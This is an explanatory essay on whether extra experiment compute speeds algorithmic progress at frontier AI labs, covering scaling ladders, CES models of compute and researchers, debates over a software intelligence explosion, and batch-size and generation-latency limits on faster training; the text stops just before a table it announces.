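# Does More Research Compute Speed Up Algorithmic Progress at Frontier AI Labs?

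## What research compute is, and what counts as algorithmic progress

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, need computing power (compute) to serve their customers and to train the models they release. They also need a lot of it for experiments, the trial runs researchers use to decide which changes to a model's design, training method or data to keep. If one company's stock of chips for experiments grew tenfold while its staff stayed the same, how much faster would it find better algorithms?

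Ten times as much research compute could make algorithmic progress ten times as fast, no faster at all, or, with diminishing returns, something in between. If the pace of discovery rose with the square root of compute, it would be about 3.2 times as fast. Because progress compounds, these differences in pace would produce much larger differences in efficiency. For example, if a lab's methods become three times as efficient each year (an invented figure), doubling the pace would make them nine times as efficient each year. At 3.2 times the pace they would become more than thirty times as efficient each year, and at ten times the pace nearly 60,000 times.

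### From a small test to a final training run

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, chips pass text through the network in short pieces called tokens, the network predicts each next token, and the training software shifts the parameters slightly to shrink the errors. The average error is called the loss. A training run takes an enormous number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calculates the total with the common rule of six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

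For example, the AI company Reflection trained its model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, and Beam uses 23.4 billion "active" parameters for each token, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). By the rule of six, the main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run used 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, and further stages of training followed.

Testing every idea at that size would take too much compute. Jeff Dean of Google told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that researchers there narrow down ideas at small scale, test the remaining ones at medium scale and then in larger experiments, and only then settle the recipe for the final model. Reflection did the same with a formal "ladder" of models, from about 0.3 billion to 6 billion active parameters. Within any one test, every model was trained on the same number of tokens per parameter.

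Suppose a researcher proposes that each layer of the network should read the output of all earlier layers, instead of only the layer directly below. The table shows the idea moving up a ladder like Reflection's. It assumes about 1,000 tokens per parameter on every rung, as in Beam's own run, so compute rises with the square of model size. The idea, the chip allocations for the three tests and the gains are made up.

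| Active parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Share of final run | Chips and running time | Gain from the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 0.05% | 64 chips, 30 hours | 1.30× |
| 2 billion | 2.4 × 10²² | 0.7% | 256 chips, 5 days | 1.22× |
| 6 billion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 7% | 1,024 chips, 11 days | 1.15× |
| 23.4 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% | 6,144 chips, 4 weeks | unknown |

Testing starts at half a billion parameters because Reflection found little signal in smaller models. To interpret the result, the lab needs a baseline curve, fitted to runs of the existing recipe, that predicts the loss for any amount of compute. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses the form L = aCᵇ + c, where L is loss, C is compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows. The new model used 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP and reached a loss that the old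 recipe would reach only at 1.95 × 10²¹. Dividing the second number by the first gives the gain of 1.30.

At 2 billion parameters the gain shrinks to 1.22, and at 6 billion to 1.15. Reflection treats changes of less than 5% as noise, so the idea still passes, but a straight line fitted to the three results against the logarithm of compute gives a gain of only about 1.07 at full size. Someone has to decide whether that is worth the added complexity. In Reflection's procedure, the lab then combines an accepted change with others and trains the next-largest model with all of them to see whether they interfere with each other.

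The last cell of the table is empty because a lab that has just spent four weeks on the final run will not spend another four training the same model without the idea. The lab therefore never learns how much the idea contributed at that scale, and can only compare the finished model with the prediction from the smaller ones. Noam Shazeer, also of Google, told Patel that experiments at the largest scale are "N = 1".

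With ten times the chips, this lab could therefore run ten times as many tests on a given rung, or the same number of tests on models about 3.2 times larger. Which is more useful depends on how well small tests predict results at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, cites this remark as a reason to think experiments need a lot of compute. Lourie and colleagues attribute much of the problem to careless tuning. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and searching through hundreds of combinations can make tiny models informative. If that is right, a lab could learn much more from small models, although each test would then require hundreds of runs.

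Where small tests mislead, labs need near-frontier experiments, which are trial runs close enough in size to the biggest current models to show whether an idea works at that scale. These experiments need more compute as the biggest models grow, so a lab whose experiment compute and final training runs both grow tenfold can run only the same number of them as before.

### R&D compute and experiment compute

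The final training run produces the version of a model that a lab releases. R&D compute is all the compute a lab uses to develop models, including final training runs but not serving customers. Experiment compute is R&D compute minus the final training runs. According to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, it includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, tests of ideas before the lab commits to a final run, and models that are never released. Some of these trial runs are very big. In Lockwood's transcript, *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff recall "a number of very large de-risking runs" during their work on that model.

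The line between experiment compute and final training compute is less clear than the definition suggests. Generating synthetic data counts as experiment compute here, even though the data may be used to train the released model. OpenAI's reported figures for 2024 separate "training" from "research" compute without explaining the split, so Epoch AI adds the two together. It also matters whether compute is measured in dollars or in operations. According to Denain and Wu, experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so a dollar of experiment compute usually performs fewer operations than a dollar of final training.

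AI agents that write research code also run on a lab's chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the compute for running models on research tasks as a separate input from experimental compute. This is sensible because running agents adds something like labour, while experimental compute lets a lab run more tests.

### Measuring an improvement

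Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the required compute, so halving the requirement doubles the efficiency. The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading because most estimates also include improvements in data. They compare whole models from different dates, and newer models tend to have better data as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" for this reason.

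The measure for a single innovation is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the innovation cuts the compute needed for the same result. The gains in the table are compute-equivalent gains. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the measure to compare techniques as different as teaching a model to use tools and prompting it more cleverly.

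Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain. Suppose a lab's best model last year took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The lab has since found a method that gets the same result with a third of the compute, and it uses that method in a run ten times larger, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Matching the new model with last year's methods would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so effective compute has risen 30-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances mean equal multiples, the new method accounts for about a third of that rise and the extra training compute for the rest.

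The arithmetic assumes that the factor of three holds in the larger run, and it may not. An innovation is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method with a gain of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A lab that adopted such a method early and then only built bigger models would show rapid algorithmic progress for years without discovering anything further. So more compute can raise measured progress either by helping researchers find new methods through experiments or by increasing the gain from existing methods through larger training runs. The question about the tenfold increase in chips concerns discovery, but most measurements include both effects.

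Another problem is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model reaches a given capability with very little compute of its own, which looks like a large efficiency gain if nobody counts the compute used for the large model. Epoch AI notes that distillation does not let a lab go beyond the best model it already has.

### Four things that could set the pace

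Experiment compute could limit discovery, but so could researchers and their taste, the supply of good ideas, or serial time. Each bottleneck would produce different evidence.

If experiment compute is the limit, researchers have more promising ideas than they can test, and new hires add little because they share the same chips. Labs that receive a large delivery of chips should pull ahead in algorithms as well as model size, and progress should slow when deliveries stop. Long queues for chips would be consistent with this but would be weak evidence on their own, since researchers do not usually pay for the chips they request and could use almost any number of them.

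If a lab were short of researchers, its extra chips would go to lower-priority ideas or to finer tuning of old ones. Progress would depend heavily on research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth trying, and labs would bid very high for the few people who have it. A small team with good taste could match a rival with many times its compute. Ordinary engineering could also limit progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a chain of work that runs from designing an improvement, through writing evaluations, building test infrastructure and catching bugs, to adding the winning idea to a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others.

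Progress might also be limited by a shortage of good ideas. If so, each further gain would take more effort than the last, even with more researchers and chips, as Cunningham and colleagues report for industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Separate labs would also keep arriving at the same few innovations. However, Forethought suggests that larger training runs may "unlock" ideas that are useless or invisible at smaller scales, in which case buying compute would increase both the supply of ideas and the capacity to test them.

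Serial time is the calendar time that must pass because each step needs the result of the one before. The hypothetical idea in the table needs more than six weeks of running time alone to pass all four rungs. With ten times the chips, a lab could test ten such ideas at once, but it might not finish testing any of them sooner. If serial time were the main constraint, labs with very different budgets would improve at similar speeds, and shortening each run would help more than adding capacity for extra runs. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a lab with the same total compute as a present-day one but far fewer researchers and much less calendar time. Anyone who expects that lab to make much less algorithmic progress already believes that compute alone does not determine the pace.

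Progress could easily be limited by both chips and researchers, and their relative importance can change. A lab that buys enough chips to end a shortage may then lack people who can use them. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, chips and researchers are substitutes, and plenty of one largely makes up for a lack of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and near 0, adding more of one is nearly useless without more of the other.

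### Rivalry and forecasts

Labs buy compute without first establishing whether it speeds up algorithmic progress, because they also need chips to serve customers and train bigger models. A lab that orders too few chips cannot quickly catch up with a rival that ordered more, so each lab's purchases push the others to buy. OpenAI, for example, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. This spending is weak evidence that experiment compute speeds up algorithmic progress, because a lab that doubted it would still have good reasons to keep pace with its rivals.

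The answer matters more to forecasters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress to estimate a median date of late 2032 for the near-complete automation of AI research. If algorithmic progress depends on compute, those two rates are not independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. If a shortage of chips or electricity stopped compute growth, effective compute would still triple every year if algorithms kept improving at the same rate, but it would grow more slowly if their progress depended on compute. The same dependence affects whether AI systems that do research could cause a runaway acceleration with a fixed stock of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent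 an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that compute may remain the constraint even after AI takes over the thinking if progress requires experiments at frontier scale, but that it constrains researchers less if they can extrapolate from smaller experiments.

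## Economic models of compute and researchers as inputs to discovery

Economists were modelling how research effort turns into better technology long before anyone trained a language model, and many forecasts of AI progress borrow an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI by letting A stand for algorithmic efficiency and L for research labour. With a constant for scale, it reads:

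improvement in A = θ · A^φ · L^λ

The left side is how much A rises over a short period, say a month. θ (theta) is the constant. φ (phi) measures how much a lab's existing knowledge helps or hinders its next discovery, and λ (lambda) how much faster progress gets when more people work at once. The equation does not yet include compute.

### Harder ideas and duplicated work

People usually quote AI progress in multiples, such as a tripling each year, so we divide both sides by A to get its growth rate, θ · A^(φ−1) · L^λ. If φ is below 1, the exponent on A is negative, so each gain a lab makes slightly lowers this growth rate. The lab then has to add researchers to keep the rate constant.

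*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that sustaining progress took more and more research effort in every field it examined. Its best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of chip density, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If progress were proportional to headcount, a workforce of the old size would need about 36 years for a doubling that used to take two. AI research has also used up some easy gains that a lab can make only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions removing duplicated text from training data scraped off the web and correcting the balance between model size and amount of data.

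λ is at most 1. When it is lower, researchers are "stepping on toes", meaning that people who work in parallel partly repeat each other's work. A factory with twice the inputs can make everything twice, but as Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out, a second copy of the same algorithm is worth almost nothing. At λ = 0.5, doubling the effort speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.4.

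Trammell thinks even a constant λ of 0.5 is too generous, because a million times the effort would still make progress a thousand times as fast, and more effort would speed it up further without limit. In his example of a robot factory, no number of today's engineers could double productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. He instead proposes capping effective research effort at the amount of work people can currently divide up and recombine. He thinks a lack of inputs has usually been the tighter limit in the past, so the cap may not matter much for a tenfold increase in chips. It matters more for the case he has in mind, a millionfold increase in AI researchers.

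### Adding compute to the equation

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu put compute into the equation in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They replace L with a function F that combines experiment compute, K, and research labour, L, into a single quantity of research effort:

improvement in A = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

For F they use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution form, or CES, which is standard in economics:

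F = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. σ is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ (rho) is the same information in a form that suits the algebra: positive when chips and researchers are substitutes, negative when they are complements. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but as σ approaches 1 it turns into K^γ · L^(1−γ), known as the Cobb-Douglas form. As σ approaches 0, F becomes simply the smaller of K and L.

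If today's K and L are both set to 1 and weighted equally, F is also 1. Ten times the compute raises K to 10 and leaves L at 1. For σ = 0.83, ρ is −0.2, so K^ρ is 10^−0.2, or 0.631. Its average with the researchers' 1 is 0.8155, and raising that to the power 1/ρ, which is −5, gives F = 2.8. With unlimited chips, K^ρ would shrink to zero and F would be 0.5^−5, or 32, so research could never go more than 32 times as fast without more researchers.

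When σ = 2.58, ρ is 0.612. Ten raised to the power 0.612 is 4.10, the average of 4.10 and 1 is 2.55, and 2.55 raised to the power 1.63 is 4.6. There is no ceiling in this case.

| σ | ρ | Speed with 10× compute | The same if λ = 0.5 | Speed with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 4.6× | 2.1× | no limit |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2× | 1.8× | no limit |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8× | 1.7× | 32× |
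| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4× | 1.6× | 5.7× |
| 0.61 | −0.64 | 2.1× | 1.5× | 3.0× |
| 0 | −∞ | 1× | 1× | 1× |

The highest value of σ is one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates for AI labs. Tadepalli takes the baseline value of 0.61 from an existing model of AI automation and allows values from 0 to 0.83. The baseline applies only loosely to the question here, because "compute" in that paper means the chips that run AI researchers, and the paper leaves out experiments.

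In every row of the third column except the bottom one, a lab with ten times the chips and the same staff would go between two and five times as fast, before any penalty for duplication. That range is fairly narrow compared with the last column, which runs from 3 to infinity. σ matters little unless the change in compute is extreme. For example, a 10% increase in compute adds about 5% to research effort whether σ is 0.83 or 2.58.

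The weights matter about as much as σ. If compute had a weight of two-thirds instead of one-half, the Cobb-Douglas answer would rise from 3.2 to 4.6, the same increase as from moving σ from 1 to 2.58. Cunningham and colleagues show how to infer the weight from a lab's accounts. A lab that minimises its costs shifts money between chips and staff until an extra dollar buys the same amount of research from either. At that point, compute's share of research spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when compute rises by 1%, which is γ when today's inputs are set to 1. If labs choose badly, the two are no longer equal, but one can still infer from the shares what the labs believe.

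The bottom row assumes that chips and researchers are in balance today. At σ = 0 the two are strict complements, so only the scarcer input limits a lab's speed. If a lab had enough researchers for four times its present chips, ten times as many chips would make it only four times as fast. So even under strict complementarity, the effect of more chips depends on which input is scarce.

### How long the faster pace lasts

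The speeds in the table apply on the day the chips arrive. If ideas get harder to find, the growth rate then falls as A rises, and without further growth in staff or chips it eventually returns to its level before the chips arrived. The time this takes depends on the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which economists call the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

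Tadepalli collects estimates of the return to research, with central values of 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. If the delivery multiplies research effort by 3.2, the Cobb-Douglas result, the lab returns to its old growth rate once the efficiency of its algorithms has risen by a factor of 3.2 raised to the power of the return to research. That factor is 2.6 with the chess value and about nine with the language-model value. The lab keeps the better algorithms, but it needs more chips or more people to keep the faster pace. A rapid run of discoveries after a big purchase therefore would not show that a lab can sustain that rate.

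### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped devise the slow-company comparison, guesses that algorithmic progress would go about half as fast with the same human researchers and a fifth of the compute. He was replying to Josephson's essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which argues that the algorithmic advances with the largest effects take the most compute to find.

The guess rests on a Cobb-Douglas formula in which progress rises with compute to the power 0.5, so a fivefold cut in compute would make progress 2.2 times slower. From survey numbers behind the *AI 2027* scenario, he calculates an exponent of 0.43, which would make progress 2.0 times slower. If AI systems did all the research, he would expect the same cut to make progress about 3.5 times slower, because the lab would lose AI researchers as well as experiments.

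With these exponents, a tenfold increase in compute speeds up progress by a factor of 2.7 to 3.2. The exponents describe the overall response of progress to compute, after any penalty for parallel work, so they correspond to γ times λ in the equation above. With equal weights, λ is therefore at least 0.86. If duplication is a serious problem, with λ nearer 0.5, a fivefold cut in compute should slow progress less than Greenblatt expects, unless compute deserves much more than half the weight.

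The estimate is an informed judgement about small changes from today's position, and it cannot establish how well researchers can replace chips. If λ is 1 and the weights are equal, the CES formula implies that a fivefold cut in compute slows progress 2.4 times at σ = 0.83 and 1.8 times at σ = 2.58. The estimate of "about twofold" is consistent with both, but it is evidence against σ = 0 with balanced inputs, where progress would be five times slower.

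### When near-frontier experiments are the input

So far a unit of compute has been equally useful whatever the size of the models a lab is building. Whitfill and Wu doubt this, since larger models need larger tests. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* they therefore try a second version, in which F combines researchers with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, E:

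E = x · K_research / K_training

K_research is the compute for experiments, and K_training is the compute for training frontier models. If the two are equal, the lab can run one experiment at full scale. The factor x accounts for smaller experiments. If researchers can reliably extrapolate from runs a thousand times smaller than the frontier, x is 1,000 and the same compute is enough for a thousand useful experiments.

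Ten times the research compute now has very different effects depending on what the lab does with its final runs:

- If they stay the same size, E rises tenfold and the table above still applies.
- If they triple, E rises 3.3-fold and the Cobb-Douglas speed-up falls from 3.2 to 1.8.
- If they grow tenfold too, E does not change at all, and the extra chips do nothing for the pace of discovery.

Better algorithms do not raise E either. They reduce the compute each experiment needs and make final runs more powerful by the same factor, so the ratio does not change.

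A larger x would help, but only if it keeps growing, because researchers who extrapolate only as well as they did last year gain nothing once the frontier has advanced. The size of x is also unclear. According to one reply to Josephson, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from experiments a thousand times smaller. But forecasting how one training recipe will scale is easier than ranking fifty new ones, so x for testing ideas could be much lower than 1,000.

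Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ also depends on which version is used, dropping from 2.58 with total compute to roughly zero with near-frontier experiments. They do not say which version is right, so the same data are consistent both with researchers largely being able to replace chips and with adding researchers not helping without more big experiments.

### Davidson's case against a hard ceiling

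Most of the argument about σ comes from a dispute over the reverse case, where compute stays fixed and research labour grows enormously. Tom Davidson discusses this case in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which has a similar title to Whitfill and Wu's paper. A software intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration of AI research on a fixed stock of chips, and sceptics expect it to hit a ceiling soon. Because the CES formula treats its two inputs alike when their weights are equal, the last column of the table also gives the ceiling for this case.

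Epoch AI based its sceptical case on an estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Davidson converts this to ρ ≈ −0.4, which caps progress at about six times today's speed, no matter how many capable AI researchers are added. Across the economic estimates he knows of, the cap ranges from about 2 to 100 times today's speed.

He has several reasons to distrust those figures. The underlying studies usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. Studies over longer periods find more substitution, perhaps because firms invent new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Jones,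 2004) gives some theoretical support for the long-run finding. It shows that if the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, with a few ideas far better than the rest, production as a whole takes the Cobb-Douglas form.

Manufacturing studies also count workers without measuring whether they have become cleverer or quicker, which could matter more than numbers in research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives this some support by separating coding capacity from research taste. More coding capacity helps less and less as experiment compute runs short, while better research taste raises the value of each experiment. If that split is right, a single σ for "researchers" is too crude, because a compute shortage might quickly limit a lab full of good engineers but not one with a few people of exceptional taste.

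Davidson's other main argument is that AI can progress by more than one route. CES with a low σ assumes that the scarcest input limits progress, but a lab short of chips could still advance through small experiments, better-designed ones, or software around the model that needs little training. Only one of these has to work. The AI Futures Project also expects that labs with vast amounts of labour could shift towards research that needs less compute, although its model doesn't include this shift.

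His least convincing argument in the Forethought essay relies on his own estimate of the maximum speed of progress, which is the point in dispute. After considering what unlimited researchers could do and talking to people in the field, he finds a maximum below 10 times today's speed implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. From this he concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He accepts that a sceptic could insist on a low maximum.

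A critic commenting on the essay offered stronger support from history. Between 2012 and 2025, compute for AI experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold, and the number of researchers grew perhaps a few thousandfold. If the two are in balance now and ρ is −0.4, the formula implies that compute was so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1%, which is hard to believe for the early years of deep learning. With ρ at −0.2, the figure is about 8%, which is still low. Davidson found the objection compelling and moved further towards values of ρ above −0.2.

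The same critic sketched an asymmetric alternative in which more compute always speeds up progress, but extra labour multiplies the pace only up to some cap. If research works like that, fixed compute could stop an intelligence explosion, yet a lab that bought ten times as many chips would still gain a lot. Proof that the gains from labour are capped would therefore not show that the gains from compute are capped too.

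### Should bigger training runs have slowed progress already?

Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. The obvious objection, based on the near-frontier model, is that the experiments that now need less compute are also further from the frontier, so the number of relevant experiments has not changed.

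His first answer in the Forethought essay is that researchers may manage with experiments at ever smaller fractions of the frontier scale. His second is that the world can already run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it used to, because over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI compute. If near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

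This would be a strong point if the premise held inside each lab, where the experiments happen. Another commenter pointed out that a company that raises its spending per model from $1 million to $100 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each at a thousandth of the full scale. E would then have stayed constant at that company while falling for the world as a whole. Davidson replied that the compute labs use for their final runs has probably grown faster than their total compute, since OpenAI's biggest runs in 2015 used far less than a tenth of its compute, but he was not confident about this.

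Josephson has a different answer, which is that experiments now considered small are enormous by the standards of a few years ago. A test on dozens or hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips, for example, is minor only next to a run like GPT-4's training. Such mid-sized experiments may be enough to find ideas that work at scale, which would explain why progress continued without many runs near the frontier. It would also mean that progress continued because labs kept buying chips. A reply to Josephson adds that scale-dependent innovations may have kept measured progress steady while discovery got harder, which would hide the slowdown Davidson expected.

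The near-frontier model also withstands the historical objection that weakened the simple model, because E has not grown a hundred-million-fold and may have shrunk slightly. Davidson guesses that researchers' effective contribution, after allowing for duplication and falling average quality, has grown only about tenfold in a decade. With such small changes, even ρ = −0.4 leaves both inputs useful, and he concedes that this looks roughly realistic. The model also explains why labs keep spending so heavily on compute as chips get cheaper. With a low σ and plain compute as the input, compute's share of the budget ought to fall, but a near-frontier experiment gets more expensive whenever the frontier advances faster than chip prices drop.

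Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, defined as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware. A range that wide is reasonable when the form of F is itself in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues think nobody yet knows that form, and suggest measuring directly how progress responds to each input. The best test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, but this would be expensive. A much cheaper test is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

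## How far extra compute can shorten the wait for results

The economic models measure compute as a total, so a thousand chips for one day and ten chips for a hundred days are the same input, even though the difference matters greatly to a researcher waiting for a result. A lab can use extra chips to run more experiments at once, but using them to finish one experiment sooner is much harder.

Running more experiments at once mostly takes more chips. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 runs as large as GPT-4's each month, and expected another Microsoft site to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4's original training run took 90 to 100 days. At 23 runs a month, the Atlanta site could complete one about every 31 hours on average, but a single run would not necessarily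 finish in 31 hours.

### Why larger batches stop helping

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and calculate the gradient, the direction in which to shift each parameter to lower the loss. The next step needs the shifted parameters, so the steps must run one after another. The simplest way to use more chips is to enlarge the batch, which averages out some of the noise in the gradient. Each step then makes more progress, and the run needs fewer steps. Once the gradient is nearly exact, though, more text per step adds almost nothing.

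McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for this trade-off:

(S/S_min − 1) · (E/E_min − 1) = 1

To reach a given performance, a training run takes S steps and processes E examples. The lowest possible values are S_min and E_min, but no single run can reach both. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. A run at that batch size needs twice the minimum number of both steps and examples.

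| Batch size | Steps | Examples processed | Speed-up from a further 10× chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × critical | 11 × minimum | 1.1 × minimum | 5.5× |
| critical | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum | 1.8× |
| 10 × critical | 1.1 × minimum | 11 × minimum | 1.1× |

The last column assumes that the batch size grows with the number of chips and that each step takes the same time. With ten times the chips, a lab that already trains at the critical batch size would train the same model 1.8 times as fast but use 5.5 times as much compute.

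McCandlish and colleagues admit to "many unfounded assumptions" in their derivation, but it predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten on tasks from image recognition to the video game Dota 2. Their shortcut for estimating the critical size from the noise in the gradient has done worse on language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical size directly by continuing training from saved copies of two partly trained models at several batch sizes. The shortcut's estimates were too low by several orders of magnitude. The measured size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. By starting with small batches and doubling the batch size twice, they trained a billion-parameter model in 43% fewer steps, with a slightly lower loss.

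Longer runs can use larger batches, but the usable batch size grows more slowly than the run. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a fitted law in which the critical batch size rises with the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. With ten times as many tokens, batches can be about three times as large, so the run still needs 3.4 times as many steps. The law may slightly underestimate the usable batch size. It gives a critical size of about 1.2 million tokens for a run of 10.4 billion, but *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found almost no loss of quality at 2 million.

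Better algorithms can also move the limit. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) compared two optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes. Muon could reach the same loss as the widely used AdamW in shorter runs or on fewer chips. But *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) shows mathematically that, even with Muon, larger batches reduce the number of steps only down to a floor.

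### Splitting one step among more chips

A lab can also keep the batch size fixed and split each step's arithmetic across more chips, but the chips then spend more of their time exchanging partial results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled this in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*. In their model, when network bandwidth is the limit, extra chips still speed up the run, but the share of their capacity in use typically falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times as many chips would then train the model about five times as fast.

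Eventually the limit becomes latency, the fixed delay in starting a calculation or sending a message, and further chips do nothing. The layers of a network have to run in order, forwards and then backwards, and each adds its delay. The shortest possible run takes

4 · L · t · (D/b)

where L is the number of blocks of layers, t the delay for one matrix multiplication, D the number of training tokens and b the batch size. With the paper's typical values of 100 blocks, 9 microseconds and 4 million tokens per batch, a run on 23.8 trillion tokens, the length of Beam's, could not finish in less than about six hours. Beam's run took nearly four weeks, so latency is a distant limit for a model of that kind. Falling efficiency would stop the lab much sooner.

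For a three-month training run, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that efficiency starts to drop at about 10²⁸ FLOP and that runs beyond about 10³¹ FLOP are impossible. In their model, both limits are proportional to the square of the time allowed. Cutting the run from ninety days to nine would therefore lower the first limit a hundredfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest run when they wrote. Their estimates could be off by a factor of ten or more, but they suggest that a lab with enough chips could have done the biggest runs of 2024 in days.

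Training runs have become longer even as labs have gained compute. According to Epoch AI, the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, because developers have used their additional chips to build bigger models and have also run the chips for longer. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, since hardware and algorithms improve while a run is under way, and Epoch AI expects labs to reach that limit around 2027. Ai2's open model *Olmo 3* (2025) took about 56 days from start to finish, 47 of them for the main training on up to 1,024 chips. The length of a final run is a poor guide to how long a lab waits for its experiments, which can be far shorter, but near-frontier experiments probably also involve long waits.

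### Waiting for the longest answer

Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which the model attempts problems and the software adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage is harder to speed up because the model has to write its answers before it can be updated. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a 16,000-token answer takes 16,000 passes through the network, one after another. In the standard, synchronous version, the update can't start until the last answer in the batch is finished.

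*EfficientRollout* (2026) timed how long a model with 7 billion parameters took to generate a batch of answers. Half of the answers were ready within 13 seconds and 99% within 30, but the whole batch took about 88 seconds, so the chips spent nearly two-thirds of the time on the last 1%. In *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a single unfinished answer accounted for 46–82% of the generation time.

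Generation also takes up most of the time in each training step. During the more demanding stage of reinforcement learning for the larger model in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), it took 770 of the 889 seconds in a typical step. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports a share of 84–91% when answers are limited to 16,000 tokens and above 95% when the limit is 32,000 or more. As models reason at greater length, extra chips should therefore do less to shorten each step.

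A lab can use the idle chips to help finish the slow answers. *BatchGen* (2026) does this and also uses less precise arithmetic, but saves only 5–10% of the generation time. *TAILROLL* (2026) reports saving 34% of the generation time, or 22% of the time for the whole step. A lab can also let training continue while the slow answers finish, but the model then learns from answers that an older version of itself wrote. *DARTS* (2026) reports that this can make training unstable, and *Seer* (2025) reports that many practitioners still prefer to wait. These figures come mostly from small open models, and the leading labs may have better systems.

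Labs can instead use extra chips to generate more answers for each update, hoping to need fewer updates. This could help a lot, since McCandlish and colleagues found that batches in the millions were useful for the Dota agent. But a bigger batch is more likely to contain a very long answer.

### Six decisions in a row

Suppose a lab has to decide whether to adopt each of six changes to a new model. Each decision needs a two-week run that includes all the changes accepted so far. The lab's current chips can handle one run at a time, so the project takes 12 weeks. The table shows what the lab could do with twice as many chips.

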